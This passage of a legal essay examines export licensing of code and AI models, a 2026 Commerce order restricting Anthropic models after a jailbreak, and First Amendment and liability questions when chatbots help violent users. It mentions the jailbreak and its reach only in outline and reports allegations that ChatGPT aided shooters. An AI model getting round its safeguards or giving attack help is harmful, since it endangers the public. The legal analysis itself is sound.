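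Private research remains the largest gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that federal rules generally do not cover it, apart from the law on possessing, using and transferring certain dangerous agents. The 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all such work would take a new statute. NIH could almost certainly not fund the Fouchier and Kawaoka experiments today, because they made a dangerous virus better able to spread between mammals. But if a private foundation paid for similar work at an American laboratory that received no federal money, the policy would not forbid it, and journal editors would again have to decide whether to print the method.

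## Export licences for code and for AI models

The Dutch government used an export rule to delay Fouchier's manuscript, and American export rules can restrict information in much the same way. Federal officials have applied them to encryption programs, files for 3D-printing guns and, in June 2026, two AI models. An export rule becomes a prior restraint when it counts publication as an export, because the author then needs a licence before publishing.

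The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Both apply to technical information as well as objects, and both treat giving controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American in a Manhattan office who exports controlled information to Canada by sharing it with a Canadian.

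The State Department has also treated posting a file online as an export, since foreigners can download it. According to EFF's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2015), an author who disclosed controlled military data without a licence could face 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The list of controlled technologies ranged from firearms to medical and chemical categories, and an official could add to it. People unsure whether they needed a licence could ask, and had done so nearly 4,000 times since 2010.

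### What courts require of a licensing scheme

The Supreme Court allows some schemes for licensing speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them, it set out three safeguards. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. A court must be able to review a refusal promptly. The censor, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the law allows the suppression. Justices have since disagreed about whether this last duty applies to every scheme, because some applicants are likely to sue on their own.

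The licensing official's discretion must also be limited. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988) the Court struck down a rule that let a mayor refuse permits for newspaper boxes by saying they were not in the public interest. An official with that much freedom can punish critics without admitting it, and applicants who know this will avoid giving offence. Because these requirements concern procedure, a scheme can be unconstitutional even if the government could lawfully stop some of the speech it covers.

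### The encryption cases

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government restricted its export because foreign armies, terrorists and criminals could use it to hide their communications from American intelligence. Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish it as an academic paper, as source code (the program as programmers write it) and as instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. He sued with EFF's help, and the department then dropped its claim to control the paper.

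Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a political argument. The export rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which condense data into a short code from which nobody can recover the original. Snuffle showed how to build an encryption system around a hash function, which he thought made the distinction absurd.

The Commerce Department had taken over the encryption rules by the time the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Writing for a two-to-one majority, Judge Betty Fletcher held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, and the rules lacked the safeguards such a restraint requires.

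| What courts look for | What the encryption rules provided |
|---|---|
| A clear standard for refusing a licence | Officials asked only whether the export was consistent with "national security and foreign policy interests" |
| A short, fixed deadline | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred an application to the president, and none for an internal appeal |
| Prompt review by a court | None |
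| A duty on the government to go to court | Fletcher did not decide whether the Constitution required this |

The government argued that code, unlike a blueprint or a recipe, can control a computer without conveying information to anyone, and that officials could regulate this function without regulating speech. It did not claim that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately harm national security. Fletcher treated such harm as a narrow exception, citing the *Progressive* injunction among other authorities.

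Fletcher replied that a computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that operate the machine. People write source code partly for other people to read. She also warned that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, so the government's argument would let officials license speech whenever a machine could act on it. But she did not hold that all software is expressive, and she left object code for another case. Bernstein's English instructions were an easier case because they were "nearer the heartland of the First Amendment" than the code.

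Judge T. G. Nelson, in dissent, considered encryption code a tool for building an encryption machine, since most people who obtain it want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in discussing it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, but would not have struck them down for everyone. Nelson pointed out that the rules exempted printed articles containing the same code, which suggested that the government was not trying to suppress ideas. But the government had reserved the right to restrict printed code that a reader could easily scan into a computer, and programmers who wanted to test a colleague's work needed it in electronic form.

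The Ninth Circuit withdrew Fletcher's opinion less than five months after issuing it. Its short order of 30 September, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), called for a larger panel to rehear the case, but the dispute became moot before the rehearing took place. The opinion is not binding, though other courts still discuss its reasoning and EFF still counts the lawsuit as a victory for the principle that code is speech.

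Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, won a ruling that still stands. He taught encryption in a course on computers and the law, and according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he worried that the export rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained controlled code. An ACLU of Ohio lawyer argued his appeal.

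In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit unanimously held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. They said that what the code does matters when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it. They called for intermediate scrutiny and accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but did not decide whether it did in this case. The Commerce Department had by then amended its rules, so they sent the case back for a trial judge to consider the new version.

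### Files for printing guns

In 2012 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that promotes access to firearms, began posting files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a single-shot plastic pistol. In May 2013 the State Department asked it to remove them, saying that posting them was an unlicensed export. Defense Distributed complied, although copies stayed on other websites. It later sued and asked the court to suspend the licensing requirement during the case.

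EFF supported the lawsuit with its 2015 brief, where it disclosed that it had earlier advised Defense Distributed on its dealings with the State Department. It argued that the arms-export rules, like the encryption rules, lacked binding standards, firm deadlines and court review, and that the Justice Department had warned the State Department about this more than 30 years before. The brief concerned unclassified information that the speaker had obtained lawfully. Under the standard EFF drew from the Supreme Court, the government could still restrain technical speech when absolutely necessary to prevent a proven, immediate threat to national security.

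In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit majority held that the trial judge had reasonably put national security ahead of the plaintiffs' constitutional rights for the time being. It declined to consider whether the plaintiffs were likely to win on free speech. When the full court refused to rehear the case in 2017, dissenting judges objected that the panel had relied on a "mere assertion" of a security interest.

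The Cato Institute made a similar argument when it asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, saying that courts should review a prior restraint even when the government cites national security. The argument is fair. Anyone abroad could already download the pistol files from other sites, so the court needed to ask how much harm another posting would do. The federal government later settled, and no appeals court decided whether the licensing rule was constitutional.

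Defense Distributed then faced a November 2018 state law that made it a crime to give unlicensed people in New Jersey digital files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. The law was a criminal ban, not an export rule, but the challenge to it led an appeals court to reconsider when code counts as speech.

On 12 February 2026, in the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Cheryl Krause held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Whoever claims protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. A court should look at the kind of code, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and what it conveys. Krause observed that robbing a bank may be a good way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained which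 of its files the law covered or what they expressed, and it had turned down a chance to add those facts. Krause therefore did not decide whether gun files can be speech.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to rule that the First Amendment covers communicative code without further proof that the code is expressive. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and the Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case.

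### Code as speech and code as a tool

Fletcher objected to licensing without standards but did not say that governments cannot regulate code, and Krause accepted that some code is expressive. Their positions are closer than the two main readings of these cases suggest. On one reading, code is speech, and a government must justify restricting it as it would justify restricting a book, while on the other, a government may regulate code for what it does, as it regulates machines.

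Under *Junger*, a programmer starts with First Amendment protection and the government must produce evidence of harm. Under Krause's test, the programmer must first prove that the code communicates something. Otherwise, the government need not justify the law under the First Amendment. Krause is right that ransomware should not become protected speech merely because someone wrote it in a programming language. But her test suits lawsuits better than licensing, where an author who cannot afford to litigate may not publish. Her case did not involve a licensing scheme, so her decision does not answer Fletcher's objection to unlimited official discretion.

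### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic said the letter ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. He calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

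The stated concern was cyberattack, not biology. Someone had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. David Sacks, a former chief White House adviser on AI, said it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor software flaws that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who called the controls "a last resort". Nearly 80 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the controls. They wrote that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the models away from defenders.

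The government never published the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for any activity the department finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and the department has often used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. If the department relied on this power in June, the order did not fit it well, because a jailbreak that helps find software flaws has no obvious connection with weapons of mass destruction. The department may have had another, undisclosed ground.

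It is also unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit the export rules best. But the weights stay on the company's servers when customers use a model over the internet, so controlling them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users. The rules also cover "technology", meaning information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include some of a model's answers. The order apparently went further, covering any use of the models. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software remotely, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

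EFF objected that "code is speech" and that restricting AI models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption did. It also argued that export controls are easy to abuse, especially when officials impose them without clear and fair standards, and that the government had not restricted comparable models. EFF suspected that the government was retaliating against Anthropic. The Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans, and a court had temporarily blocked the sanctions that followed. But EFF accepted that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations", provided that the rules are rational and even-handed.

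EFF's argument about standards is stronger than its comparison with encryption. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish their own code, whereas Anthropic was selling access to a service without publishing its code. The encryption cases also did not address whether model weights are expression. But when an unpublished order singles out one company, outsiders cannot tell whether the government is making a security judgment or punishing the company, which is the danger the Supreme Court described in *Lakewood*.

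Some critics of the order still wanted the government to have a similar power. A few days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model's release if outside assessment shows unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein called on Congress to write a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Such a law would answer much of Fletcher's objection, though a court might still ask whether the danger was serious enough to justify the restriction.

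The order lasted 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies, on 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions, and on 1 July Fable 5 was available to the public again. No court had ruled on the order.

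### If the concern were biological weapons

The episode shows that officials can cut off access to an AI model worldwide with one private letter, at least if the company complies. It leaves open whether a court would uphold such a letter, whatever danger the government cited.

An order based on biological weapons would fit the power over weapons of mass destruction much better than the June order did. The government would still have to explain why using a model remotely is an export. It would also have trouble justifying a ban based on nationality, which would block a Canadian vaccine researcher but not an American who wanted to make a biological weapon. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users, and a company that checked passports could have kept serving them. A ban on giving dangerous answers to anyone would match the danger more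 closely, but it would not be an export control.

### Biological information and safety testing

Export rules already cover some biological information. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the Commerce Department controls proprietary information on producing certain pathogens and toxins, such as the 1918 influenza virus and ricin, and the State Department controls technical data on biological agents modified for military use. Both departments exempt information that is already public, and the Commerce Department also exempts fundamental research. A chatbot that repeats a published article should therefore raise no export problem. But confidential test results usually do not qualify for these exemptions, and a model trained only on public sources may combine them into new information that the rules control.

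Bloomfield and colleagues argue that these rules can make AI models less safe. Before releasing a model, companies ask biologists and other specialists to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the best specialists are foreign, so showing them a prompt or a test result may be a deemed export even if everyone works in the same Californian office. A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing in weeks. A company can delay its release, accept a weaker test without foreign experts, or risk breaking the law. The June directive created a similar problem by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models whose safeguards the government wanted the company to fix.

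The Commerce Department also forbids Americans to provide, without permission, any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this rule should not cover an honest attempt to find out what a model can do. They want the department to say so, because American testers who succeed in getting dangerous answers might otherwise fear prosecution.

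The obstacles vary in severity. Under the Commerce Department's rules, companies can share information about some biological technology without a licence with people from the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's rules are stricter, and its exemptions for close allies exclude biological agents. Both departments can issue licences that last several years. Bloomfield and colleagues do not name a test that a company abandoned because of export controls, but in October 2025 OpenAI listed the controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked the government for a general authorisation.

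The same rules may also encourage companies to test their models. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a company could be responsible for an unlicensed export if its public chatbot gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, so it has a reason to find out beforehand what the model will reveal. If so, export law may already restrict some AI help with weapons, though only when the user is foreign and the information is not public.

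Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the controls and ask both departments for clear guidance, faster decisions with guaranteed response times, and narrow exceptions for good-faith testing. Approved organisations could then work with foreign specialists from low-risk countries without a separate licence for each exchange, subject to screening, record-keeping and audits. This would help large AI companies and their established contractors most. An independent researcher without government approval would still have to apply for a licence before showing a foreign colleague a model's output.

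## Whether an AI system's weapons instructions are protected speech

The encryption cases were about code that a person had written and wanted to publish. A chatbot, by contrast, generates its answer only after a user asks, and training sets a model's weights automatically. A court reviewing a ban on AI weapons instructions would therefore first decide whether the First Amendment covers outputs and weights at all. If it does, the court would still have to decide whether weapons instructions belong to an unprotected category, as some lessons taught by people do.

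### The *Garcia* order

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She blamed his conversations with a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, according to FIRE's web page on the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit because courts had for decades rejected similar claims against other media.

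On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot. Conway required the company to show how its chatbots resembled other media that the First Amendment protects, not just to list those media. Barthold explains that she drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett had asked whether any human makes "an inherently expressive choice" when a company lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful.

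Conway was "not prepared" to call the chatbots' output speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report carried by MTSU's First Amendment site. Courthouse News overstated the order when it summarised it as saying that language models are not speech. Conway also found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' output, and that the company could rely on that right in its defence. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she dismissed only one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and kept Google in the case because of its alleged part in building the technology.

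A defendant usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. In June 2025, FIRE filed a brief supporting an early appeal, and CDT and EFF filed one jointly. Conway decided not to allow the appeal, as EFF later reported, and the case settled. No appeals court reviewed her reasoning, and it does not bind other judges. Barrett's opinion has had more influence. Barthold complains that the Ninth Circuit and a North Carolina trial court also relied on it in 2025, in cases about social media.

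### Three arguments for coverage

CDT and EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) makes a detailed case for First Amendment coverage but takes no side on whether Garcia should have won. The two groups argue that a chatbot conversation contains human expression from both the developer and the user, and that users have a right to receive the answers.

The developer contributes by choosing training data, paying people to rate draft answers and writing rules for the model. A company could tell its raters to prefer plain language, or to mark down answers that explain how to get an abortion. CDT and EFF compare this to a cable company choosing its channels. They accept that developers cannot predict every answer, but neither could Joseph Weizenbaum, who programmed the early chatbot ELIZA by hand. One of his rules made it ask about other relatives whenever someone typed "my mother", and the rest of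 the conversation depended on what the person said.

One of their examples of a developer's editorial judgment is OpenAI's rule that its model should not give detailed, actionable steps for making or using CBRN weapons. But if a user gets weapons instructions out of a model whose developer has forbidden them, the answer contradicts the developer's choice, so it is hard to call it the developer's message. The argument is therefore much stronger for protecting a company's decision to refuse than for protecting the instructions. Barthold's partial reply is that the law also protects editors who let in material they have not checked. He cites *Hurley* (1995), in which the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a St. Patrick's Day parade although they had let in almost every group that applied. But those organisers were not claiming a group they had forbidden as their own expression, as a developer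 would be if it claimed the weapons instructions.

Users also express themselves through chatbots. Someone who asks for a poem about trees, or for a polite email to a noisy neighbour, is using the chatbot to compose his own message. The same is true of a novelist who asks for a scene in a bomb-maker's workshop. This argument gives little support to someone who wants working instructions for himself, because he is not composing a message to anyone.

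The right to receive information is the most promising argument for protecting weapons instructions because it does not require a human author. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people send in a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. CDT and EFF point out that the readers won whether or not the foreign sender had any rights. Barthold, who considers this the strongest argument for AI output, adds *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court reversed a bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that sellers liable for every book in the shop would stock fewer, leaving the public less to read. By the same reasoning, a penalty on an AI company also restricts what its users can receive.

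However, the right to receive information has limits. In 1969 the Court let people keep obscene films at home, but it later refused to extend that protection to child sexual abuse material. *Lamont* involved political magazines that any American could lawfully have printed, so it does not establish a right to receive help that it would be a crime for a person to give.

FIRE wants the First Amendment to cover AI output mainly because it fears government control over what chatbots say, a concern that has little to do with dangerous information. *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* describes a July 2025 letter in which Missouri's attorney general threatened OpenAI with an investigation because ChatGPT had ranked President Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Without First Amendment coverage, FIRE argues, officials could order the answers they wanted instead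 of merely pressing for them. CDT and EFF have a similar fear, and give the example of a state that forbids chatbots to write wedding vows for same-sex couples.

### The argument that nobody is speaking

The 2024 Lawfare article *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* rejects most of this. Its co-authors disagreed about whether California should pass a bill requiring safeguards against catastrophic misuse of AI, but agreed that the First Amendment would allow it.

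They argue that weights are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes them or can read them. Experts needed months and a great deal of computing power to begin working out what happens inside one medium-sized model. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expression when someone means to convey a particular message and an audience is likely to understand it. They argue that weights meet neither condition because nobody can interpret them, and that source code is different because programmers read it.

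The *Lawfare* article objects to treating a chatbot's outputs as its developer's speech, because the developer doesn't control what the chatbot says. A video-game writer decides what a character will say, whereas a chatbot's developer builds a system that can discuss almost anything, including the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing. On this view, the chatbot's answer is not a message from one human to another. The chatbot is a tool for making speech, and such tools get weaker protection than speech itself.

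A safety rule would therefore face only intermediate scrutiny. Preventing mass casualties is plainly an important enough interest. The co-authors think a rule would survive even if a model failed every safety test and its developer had to shelve it, much as a ban on open fires in a dry year is valid even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. The rule would not survive if officials rejected safety certificates without reading them, or set a standard so high that no company could meet it.

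The *Lawfare* argument is stronger for a model's weights than for its outputs. A rule against releasing a model applies because of what the model can do, regardless of any ideas its weights might be said to contain. A rule against answering questions about nerve agents, however, is content-based. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court demanded more than intermediate scrutiny because the ban on helping terrorist groups depended on what the speakers wanted to teach. The government still won, and a narrow rule on weapons answers might also survive the stricter test, but its defenders could not count on a court applying intermediate scrutiny.

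The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The *Lawfare* article says courts would rightly strike down a law that stopped AI systems from criticising the government. If an AI system's output is nobody's speech, that law can be invalid only because it deprives users of the criticism. The article therefore accepts some version of the right to receive information. CDT and EFF, in turn, write that First Amendment coverage would not settle which level of scrutiny applies or rule out liability. The two sides still disagree about how strictly courts should review a rule that keeps dangerous answers from users who have a lawful use for them.

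The co-authors also argue that even if output is speech, the dangerous capabilities would "almost certainly" fall into a weakly protected category, such as speech integral to criminal conduct. This is too confident, because courts treat speech as integral to criminal conduct based on its connection with a crime and on what somebody intended or knew, and both are difficult to establish when a machine gives the answer.

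### Whose knowledge counts

Assume, then, that the First Amendment covers the output. For human teachers, *Rice* and *Arthur* turned on the teacher's purpose or knowledge.

In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article for FIRE, Tone (2026) likewise distinguishes a stranger who explains in general terms how people commit a crime from one who coaches you through robbing a bank you have named. Unlike a book, a chatbot can do what the coach does, because it can fit its answer to a plan the user has just typed.

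What is missing is a person with the guilty knowledge. The law has no settled meaning for a model's intent or knowledge, so a court could handle this in at least three ways:

- It could ask only what people at the company knew. Usually nobody has read the conversation, so there would be no knowledge and no offence.
- It could treat the model like an employee, whose knowledge the law often attributes to the employer. The company would then "know" of every plan that any user typed. A single failure among billions of answers could amount to a serious crime, even if the company had worked hard to prevent it.
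- It could ask whether the company deliberately avoided finding out. This approach follows existing law on wilful blindness, but it reaches only a company that had reason to suspect something and chose not to look.

The first approach fits the existing statute best, since Congress wrote the statute for people. Oddly, though, it would mean that a tutor could go to prison for 20 years for giving instructions to someone who had announced a plan to kill, while a company whose AI system gave that person the same instructions would commit no offence.

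That result is easier to accept if we distinguish punishment from regulation. Mental-state requirements protect speakers from punishment for what their listeners do, but they don't give anyone a right to be taught. Someone who has said he plans to kill has no First Amendment claim to instructions, so a law requiring a chatbot to refuse him would restrict very little protected speech, even if nobody at the company could be prosecuted for the answer. A law that also required refusals to people who had stated no violent purpose would be much harder to defend, and would have to rest on the danger of the information itself, as Volokh's exception for catastrophic harms does.

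### One violent user and three parties

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he wants to kill people at a public event and asks for help with a weapon. The company's rules forbid such answers, but the safeguards fail and the chatbot helps him. In a second case, he downloads an open-weight model, which anyone may copy and run, and makes the same request on his own computer. The table applies the rules for human speakers to the user, the developer running the chatbot, and the distributor that put the open weights online.

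| Rule | User | Developer | Distributor of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement | No. He urges nobody to act | Very unlikely. The answer instructs him, and the company does not intend an attack | No |
| Intent offence in section 842(p) | No, unless he passes the instructions on for a crime | No, unless the company wanted the answers to serve violent crime | No, unless it released the weights for that purpose |
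| Knowledge offence in section 842(p) | No. He is the pupil | Turns on whether his message counts as the company's knowledge | No. It never sees his message |
| Ordinary aiding and abetting | He is the main offender if he attacks | No, without a wish for the attack to succeed | No, for the same reason |
| Negligence | Victims can sue him over the attack | Turns on whether the company owed the victims a duty of care and could foresee the harm | A weaker claim, because it had no contact with him |
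| Volokh's exception for catastrophic harm | No right to the answer | The state could forbid the answer, whatever the company knew | The state could restrict the release |

A user who asks an AI system for weapons instructions is not teaching anyone, so the statute on instruction does not reach him. But his messages would be strong evidence if prosecutors charged him with attempting an attack or trying to make a biological weapon. Typing his plan to an AI system gives him no additional First Amendment protection.

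The developer's liability depends on the unsettled point about knowledge and on whether a company "teaches" or "distributes" through an automated service. A court could well find that it does, because a company that sold recorded bomb-making lessons from an unattended website would still be distributing them. But the company would commit the offence only if it knew about the particular user, and general awareness that some users are dangerous would not be enough.

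Civil claims are more flexible. Plaintiffs often accuse AI companies of selling a defective product, a theory that does not require them to prove fault. Tone thinks this theory is a poor fit for words. He relies on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which two foragers needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating mushrooms it wrongly called safe. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher because a book's ideas, unlike its paper and binding, are not a product. The court also held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. Tone cites similar rulings on Dungeons & Dragons, a metalworking manual and an Ozzy Osbourne song.

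Those precedents protect a chatbot that answers general questions. They offer less protection in this example, because the mushroom publisher had not heard from a reader who wanted to poison someone. Tone accepts that a chatbot differs from a book in this respect and that courts have allowed some claims over speech closely tied to a crime, though he calls those decisions controversial among free-speech advocates. He still thinks a developer would usually win, because it has less reason to foresee a particular attack than a publisher that addresses a guide to terrorists and names the building, even if the chatbot and the guide could give a user identical information.

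The distributor faces the least legal risk of the three. Liability rules that depend on what a defendant knew rarely apply to it, because it deals with the public at large, as the publisher of a manual does. It also has the least control over what happens next. Once a user has the file, the distributor cannot refuse him, close his account or repair a failed safeguard. A government that wanted to prevent harm from open weights would therefore have to act before the release, which revives the disputes over whether weights are speech and whether a licensing rule would be a prior restraint.

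### When the company has flagged the user

Now change one fact. Before the user asks for help, the company's monitoring system has flagged his account for violent messages.

An automatic flag does not by itself amount to knowledge. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its system flags 99% of the plotters and one in 10,000 of everyone else. It would flag 99 plotters and about 10,000 harmless people, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users would be dangerous. The Justice Department's draft of the bomb-making statute would have required awareness of a "high probability" that the recipient had a criminal plan, and such a flag falls far short of that.

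The position changes if an employee reads the conversation, concludes that the man means what he says and leaves the account open. Someone at the company then knows of the plan while the service keeps answering him, which is close to the case of the private tutor who teaches a pupil after hearing about his plot. Under *Arthur*, the answers he received before the review would not count against the company, but the later ones might. If the company closes the account and he secretly opens another, the company probably does not know whom it is helping.

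A defence lawyer would cite the Supreme Court's decision in a suit that families of terrorism victims brought against Twitter. The families had relied "less on affirmative misconduct and more on passive nonfeasance", which the Court held was not enough for aiding and abetting. Giving a known plotter tailored answers is harder to call passive than leaving an account open, because the AI system writes the answers, whereas Twitter's users wrote their own posts.

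The flag makes no difference to the distributor, which cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computer. For the developer, a rule based only on knowledge creates an awkward incentive, because it favours a company that reads nothing over one that looks for dangerous users and misjudges one of them. Negligence law can create the opposite incentive, because a failure to look may itself be the fault.

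A case similar to the flagged-user one is already in court. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and stepbrother and then killed an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school. In June 2025 OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence but did not alert the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a blog post relaying the *Guardian*'s reporting, the province sued on 21 September 2026, alleging that safety staff recommended calling the police and that company leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, overruled them.

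Teachers, pupils and the school's principal had sued OpenAI earlier that month, alleging a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Global News counted 37 claims in *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the chatbot contributed. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

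The complaint about the missing warning mainly concerns the company's failure to call the police, for which it can be liable even if every answer its chatbot gave was lawful. The First Amendment is therefore a less direct defence to this claim than to one about the answers. But a court that imposed a duty to warn would push every AI company to scan more conversations, which raises a different free-speech concern. In its article on the Missouri letter, FIRE also objected to OpenAI's policy of scanning conversations and possibly reporting them to the police, because users who fear a visit from officers may stop asking questions. FIRE wrote the article before the shooting, and its objection is weaker where, as the province alleges, trained staff had read the messages and thought them dangerous.

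### Lawsuits and investigations over violence

A tracker cited by Tone lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Many concern suicide or bad medical advice. The prominent cases about violence against others involve shootings, not biological or chemical weapons, and their claims are still allegations.

The case that comes closest to involving instructions arose from a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she claims that the accused gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She also argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate. The accused gunman has pleaded not guilty to murder.

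A journalist wrote that ChatGPT had "advised" a user that a shooting would attract more media attention if it involved several children. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) disputes that word, arguing that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously come from someone planning a murder. If that is right, the case differs from the worked example in the most important respect, because the user never stated his purpose. Thousands of students might also ask when a building is busy. The question about children is more troubling, though a criminologist or a reporter could ask it too. A court would need to see the whole conversation.

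In September 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied in October that the company cannot hide its conduct behind the First Amendment, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. A ruling could address whether the First Amendment covers ChatGPT's output in a case about violence, although the judge could avoid that question by holding that OpenAI owed the victims no duty.

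Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has gone further than any other official. He announced a criminal investigation in April 2026, and on 1 June he sued OpenAI and Altman. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* describes the lawsuit as the first by a state over ChatGPT's alleged shortcomings. The lawsuit accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters, among other things. That charge would generally require showing that the company wanted the shootings to succeed, and a failure of safeguards is poor evidence of that. In September Uthmeier said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). That may mean he doubts current law is enough.

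On 28 September, Uthmeier also asked a judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). If training and releasing a model is expression, the order would look like a prior restraint on speech that does not yet exist. If a model is a tool, the order would be closer to halting the manufacture of a product, and he would mainly have to prove the danger.

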